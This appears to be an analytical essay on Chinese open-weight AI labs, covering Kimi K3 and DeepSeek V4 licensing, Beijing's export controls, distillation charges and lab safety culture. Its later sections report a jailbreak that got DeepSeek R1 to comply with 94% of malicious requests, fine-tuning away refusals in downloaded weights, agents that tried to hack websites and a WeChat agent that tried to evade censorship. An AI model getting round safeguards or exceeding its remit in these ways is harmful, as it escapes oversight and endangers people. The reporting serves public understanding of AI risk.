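A reader commented below the 2026 conversation that the guests' doubts about money were already out of date. Citing the 2025 annual reports of MiniMax and Zhipu, the reader argued that open source seemed to be becoming "an extremely explosive commercial model". OpenClaw, a free tool that lets a model operate a person's computer, had greatly increased the use of open models, whose tokens cost about a tenth as much as those of closed ones. Wang thanked the reader for "so many great points on the shortcomings of this piece", but did not answer this one.

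The companies' results support only part of the objection. Both increased their revenue quickly in 2025, but both lost more money than they took in. If Hua Han is right that they also sell closed models, their growth does not show that the open ones make money. Companies that release open models can also hurt each other. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said in July 2026 that Zhipu's shares had fallen 45% in a month, and blamed Kimi K3, a new open model from Moonshot AI.

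Moonshot's history supports Hua Han's account of openness as a tool for challengers. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones, according to Interconnected, the newsletter Kevin Xu founded. Users who found those models cheap and good at coding then made Moonshot known in the United States. Moonshot also needed other companies to run K3, because it had too few chips to serve everyone and had to pause new sign-ups after the model's debut.

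Moonshot is trying to earn money from those other companies through K3's licence. It offered the model only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 until it released the weights on 27 July. The licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, allows anyone to use and modify the model internally for free. But a company that sells access to AI models and has total revenue above $20 million over any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the licence for the previous model, K2, only required large users to display the model's name. He found seven companies offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's prices. Hosts usually undercut one another when anyone can host a model for free, so the matching prices suggest that Moonshot's agreements are having an effect.

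Those agreements carry a political risk. American officials have debated restricting Chinese models, and Interconnected argues that they could block a contract with Moonshot because it is a transaction. A free download is harder to restrict because the law may treat it as an exchange of information.

By contrast, DeepSeek (2026) released V4's weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them without payment. DeepSeek also sells V4-Pro through its paid service, so it doesn't fit Hua Han's description of labs that keep their best work closed. It has not tightened its terms since taking outside money. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the same licence for the official version that replaced the April preview.

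Competitive strategy therefore explains K3 well. Liang's 2024 comments about respect, recruitment and a wider ecosystem fit V4 better, though we can't tell from its licence which of these mattered most to him. DeepSeek has a wealthy founder and can afford to give up revenue that Moonshot needs, but its new investors may eventually want a return.

### Beijing's permission

Xi Jinping publicly supported open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after K3's debut. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", then said that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against treating Xi's support for open source as settled policy. He writes that Chinese leaders have long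 insisted on both development and security, and have not yet decided how to balance them in this case.

The speech cannot explain why labs began publishing their weights, since DeepSeek had been doing so for years, but it may affect whether they continue. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Aqib Zakaria suspected that some companies wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to. His colleague Irene Zhang replied that Xi had not said closed models were bad. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while there is no cheap, open American alternative. Her view supports the London researchers' fears about Beijing's aims more than Wang's does, but it does little to explain why a company would go along with those aims.

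Beijing was already considering limits when Xi spoke. Earlier in July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed export restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). On 16 October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but would exempt access through an API, the online connection companies use to sell access to a model.

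Six days later, an account linked to state media said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so. The proposal also gives labs a new reason to close their models, because a company might have to register before giving its weights away but would avoid the controls by selling access online.

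### The charge of copying

Many American critics say that Chinese labs are giving away work they copied. They are usually referring to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. H calls this accusation "American Copeism", from the internet slang "cope", a story people tell themselves to avoid an unpleasant fact. He objects to the belief that all Chinese innovation relies on theft, though he does not say that Chinese labs never distil. He says Americans who hold this belief fail to learn from Chinese engineering.

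H spoke in 2025, before the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it does not sell in China. In April the White House alleged "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". These are specific charges of deception, and dismissing them as cope does not rebut them.

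Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. A small number of well-chosen examples can still teach a model a lot. Anthropic published totals and described how it identified the labs, but it did not publish the exchanges, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or measure how much the exchanges improved any model.

Defenders of the Chinese labs reply that AI companies commonly distil from one another. The technique itself is ordinary. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and it allows others to learn from R1 in the same way. But Anthropic had not given permission, and it also complains about false accounts. If the practice is as common as the defenders say, it is a poor reason to single out Chinese labs, but distillation would still have helped them.

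DeepSeek's own account does not rule out some copying. In its V4 documentation, DeepSeek says that it used public web pages and licensed data for the first stage of training, and that its researchers produced questions and answers "manually or automatically" for a later stage. It does not say there whether the automatic method involved another company's model. When R1 went through peer review at *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its web data would have included text written by AI.

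Distillation cannot account for everything DeepSeek has done, because a model's answers do not reveal how its maker built it. DeepSeek could not have learned multi-head latent attention, or V4's way of compressing what the model stores about earlier text, by questioning Claude or ChatGPT. It described these designs publicly, and anyone with enough chips can test them on the released weights. But no one can tell from the weights alone how much of its models' skill at reasoning or writing code came from American models, and DeepSeek has not released the training data.

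## Belief in superintelligence and concern for safety

Liang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building towards AGI. Wang thinks few people in Chinese tech believe such statements. That disbelief would matter for safety, because a company that does not expect to build a machine more capable than people has little reason to prepare for one.

### The faith gap

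Wang describes a "faith gap" between the tech cultures of Silicon Valley and China. Many people in Silicon Valley expect AGI, while she says people in China constantly use the word without believing in it. In *Topology of "China AI"*, she told H that Chinese founders probably talk about AGI, by which she means superintelligence, because the term brings prestige and government subsidies.

Wang traces the gap to two ideas of technology. The American writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "technium" for technology as a whole, which he sees as a force that evolves in its own direction. Wang thinks Silicon Valley talks about AGI this way, as something that is coming whatever anyone decides. Chinese tech treats AI as a tool, so people there ask whether it can ship, earn money or serve the state's goals.

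In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), Wang writes that China has no Eliezer Yudkowsky or Jaan Tallinn. Yudkowsky is an American writer who was among the first to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for research on preventing that. Wang calls such people prophets, "half technical, half moral".

H agreed with her completely and called the problem "metaphysical poverty". He said Chinese engineers are so busy executing that they rarely ask what the technology fundamentally is, whereas Silicon Valley has "too many philosopher kings". He was complaining about a lack of curiosity more than a lack of caution, since engineers with no interest in that question could still test their models carefully. After ChatGPT appeared, he gave up on the Chinese forum Zhihu and spent his time on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, where people were arguing about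 what the transformer, the design behind language models, really represents.

American founders also benefit from talking about AGI, which weakens Wang's point about prestige and subsidies. Wang says that believing in AGI has become "tribal membership" in Silicon Valley, and that Mark Zuckerberg emphasises it when recruiting. If founders in both countries benefit from professing belief, their statements are a poor measure of what they believe. Wang has good evidence that people in the two countries talk differently, but the difference in what they privately expect may be smaller.

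### Eddie Wu's speech

On 24 September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at the company's annual Yunqi conference in Hangzhou. The speech did not fit the faith gap. Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only the beginning, and that AI would go on to surpass humans and improve itself.

Wu described three stages. In the first, "learning from humans", models absorb the written knowledge on the internet and learn to converse and reason. In the second, "assisting humans", they use tools, write software and carry out long tasks, on computers and in the physical world. The third, "surpassing humans", depends on two breakthroughs. AI must learn from raw data about the world instead of from people's summaries of it, and must learn to retrain itself and upgrade its own design. As an example, Wu said that a carmaker's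 chief executive now plans next year's model from customer surveys and internal discussions, while a superintelligence with all the underlying data could design a far better car.

This third stage complicates a contrast that Wang drew later. In *Mandate of AI*, she follows Zilan Qian in associating Silicon Valley with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a loop, and China with intelligence that has to deal with the physical world. Wu wants both, but he did not explain how people would control a system that rewrites itself.

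Wang thought the speech ended a long period of caution among Chinese tech founders. In 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. (Wang calls this a $300 billion offering, but that was roughly Ant's whole value. The sale would have raised about $34 billion.) Regulators then fined the ride-hailing firm Didi $1.2 billion and crippled the tutoring industry. Wang Xing of Meituan drew scrutiny even for posting a Tang dynasty poem online. In Afra Wang's account, founders gave up grand visions and talked about compliance until DeepSeek changed the mood. She considered Wu, a reserved man who seldom speaks in public, the first head of a major Chinese tech company to preach superintelligence seriously.

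Others saw a sales pitch. ChinaTalk published a shorter version of her essay as *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, and its editor wrote in a preface that Wu seemed sincere but that the change probably had more to do with investors. Alibaba's shares had jumped on the growth of its cloud business and its plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years. Alibaba had already committed to that spending when Wu made his prediction. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025): "in reality, they're selling cloud services." Wu may well believe what he said, but he and his American competitors rent out computing power, so they have good reason to like a future that needs enormous amounts of it.

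Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected on different grounds. She told NBC News that it was wrong to describe China as interested only in applications, because some researchers and parts of the government had cared about AGI and superintelligence "for a long time", though she said this was mainly true of smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek. Her point is compatible with Wang's claim that Wu was the first among the giants, but it counts against an industry-wide faith gap, since DeepSeek had announced its goal more than two years before Wu spoke. The evidence on the government is more favourable to Wang. She cites Sheehan's reading of the national "AI+" plan of 2025, which does not name AGI as a reason for its measures and focuses on using existing AI.

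Five weeks in China that August and September also tempered Wang's excitement. The appliance maker Midea was selling a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other. At a government-led start-up centre in Shanghai, a "smart mirror" checked whether visitors had applied their sunscreen evenly. The city's vast "AI Town" had dozens of buildings, many empty or unfinished, and when Wang asked a professor who worked there about it, he shrugged and said, "It's just real estate." These are good examples of people using the word AI to satisfy officials and obtain funding. They reveal less about the labs, because a company that uses AI as a label for an air conditioner is not trying to build a superintelligence.

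### How American insiders discuss China

Two weeks after Wu's speech, Wang published *The Room Where AI Happens*, an essay about a weekend at the Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, for AI researchers, policy specialists and writers. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht recalls Wang describing looking across a table, seeing Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, and concluding that this was "the room where it happens".

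Introducing The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the podcast's host says that many conversations at the Curve, including some with technical staff at leading American labs, took for granted that China would never slow down. Some people also assumed that "China doesn't care about AI safety." American companies had encouraged the idea of a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement after Donald Trump's inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War."

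Afra Wang has never argued that Chinese labs are reckless, and after visiting them she wrote that people there do not think about a race at all. Her writing could still seem to support the assumption about safety, since people who do not believe in superintelligence would hardly fear it.

### What the labs told visitors in 2026

The visits took place over nine days in late April and early May 2026. Kevin Xu of Interconnected, who names Wang as a "fellow traveler", met many researchers in their twenties, often doctoral students on internships of a year or two. Few had much to say about how their work affects society. Several people at different labs defined AGI in the same words: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" When asked about safety, they agreed that AI should not do bad things, but thought it was the government's job to make sure of that.

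Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, had the same experience. He writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that researchers met his questions about the economy, long-term risks or how models should behave with "simple confusion", as if the questions were a category error. He first attributed this to their "extreme humility", but corrected the post on 7 May to explain that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

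Wang also rejects temperament as an explanation. She argues in *Mandate of AI* that an unwritten social contract gives the state, and the academic institutions it funds, the right to decide what AI is for, and that questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning therefore do not belong to companies. She interprets the line about being replaced as "the wisdom of what not to say", because a researcher can safely predict his own redundancy to foreigners who are taking notes. Xu heard the same line as wonder at the thought of a machine more capable than its maker, but his explanation for the lack of philosophising is close to Wang's. He thinks ordinary researchers in China see no point in spending time on it because they have no way to influence policy.

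These accounts are not independent, because the travellers attended the same meetings and Wang commented on a draft of another traveller's report. That report, Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, warns that the hosts were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". An unnamed source told The Beijing News that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

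The warning applies less to what engineers at Moonshot told the visitors. They said that AI safety research was "overrated", and that the company had too little computing power to need to study the dangers of superintelligence. These remarks were unlikely to impress a group of Western AI writers, so the engineers probably meant them. Their reasoning is weak, though. Moonshot publishes its weights, so someone with far more chips can train its models further. The shortage of computing power is also becoming less of an obstacle. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese labs have reorganised around it and now treat it as "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

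Silence is harder to interpret, because a researcher who will not discuss catastrophic risk in a company conference room may never have thought about it, may consider it someone else's responsibility, or may not want to be quoted. A comment below Lambert's post suggests that some have thought about it a good deal. Its author, who claimed to work at one of the labs Lambert had visited, raised concerns that Lambert's hosts had not mentioned to him. The commenter wrote that superintelligence requires "people who are mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", and that an engineering mindset and power often overwhelm broader thinking.

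The silence does show that employees put little public pressure on the labs. Lawfare makes a similar point about Chinese society in general, where experts can advise and citizens can complain online, but neither can become an independent source of pressure on AI policy. If a Chinese company decided to skip a safety test, employees who objected would have few people to appeal to.

### Warnings and safety work

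Many warnings about AI in China come from senior scientists. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. In 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-wrote an article in *Science* on AI's extreme risks with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Both men have much the same combination of technical and moral authority that Wang says nobody in China has. Her claim holds in a narrower form, since they work within state institutions and have not built a movement outside them. Lingua Sinica also questions whether such professors' views represent those of the companies that build the models.

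At least one company researcher has publicly voiced concern about AI's impact. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) describes a rare public appearance by DeepSeek's Chen Deli at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years and thought technology companies would have to act as society's defenders. Wang's social contract would leave that subject to the state, so her rule has exceptions even at the country's most closely watched lab, but this one concerns employment rather than a loss of control over AI.

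Loss of control has since become easier to mention. Xi Jinping referred to it in the July 2026 speech in which he endorsed open source, and DigiChina's forum describes this as his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. The forum doubts that he meant what safety researchers call misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, but his distinction between "inherent" risks and secondary ones may reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves. The speech offers a way to test the explanations for the silence that spring. Researchers should now discuss the subject more freely if they were just being careful, but if they think it is the government's responsibility, Xi's interest will confirm that view.

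Chinese labs do practical safety work without much philosophy. A developer who trained AI agents, which act on a computer by themselves, told Lingua Sinica's writer that the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates advanced models. Engineers had spent months on such problems before China's internet regulator issued guidance on agents. When the writer tested an agent that Tencent had put into WeChat, the agent tried to get past China's internet censorship to find information.

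In December 2024, 17 of the companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed industry commitments to test their models for dangerous behaviour and maintain safety teams. Their models have done poorly in outside tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, an updated R1, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. The testers work for a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival, and the figures predate V4, but the difference is too large for bias alone to explain.

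### The risks of open weights

DeepSeek's own safety assessment of R1, published with its 2025 paper in *Nature*, helps to explain such results. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of an early version of GPT-4o, and much higher when combined with a separate system that screens conversations for risk. DeepSeek can run that system on its own service, but people who download the weights can leave it out. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing, a danger DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper. A closed lab can suspend a customer who misuses its model or quickly add a new filter, but DeepSeek cannot do either for a copy on somebody else's computer.

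Some people in China share this concern, though they are reluctant to criticise open models. A well-known policy expert told the visiting group that Chinese safety researchers worried that individuals could advance the most powerful models, which companies had once controlled. Lingua Sinica's writer then asked directly whether open source was a worry. The expert paused, said "no", and explained that open source helps poorer countries develop, which is also the official position.

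The question has become more urgent because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. In private conversations during the trip, people agreed that it would be a problem if such a model reached criminals, but the visitors could not find out whether a Chinese lab would publish one. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu has told Elon Musk that China will have a comparable model before the end of 2026, and an American think tank expects one by February 2027. The first Chinese lab to build one may have to decide within months what to do with its weights.
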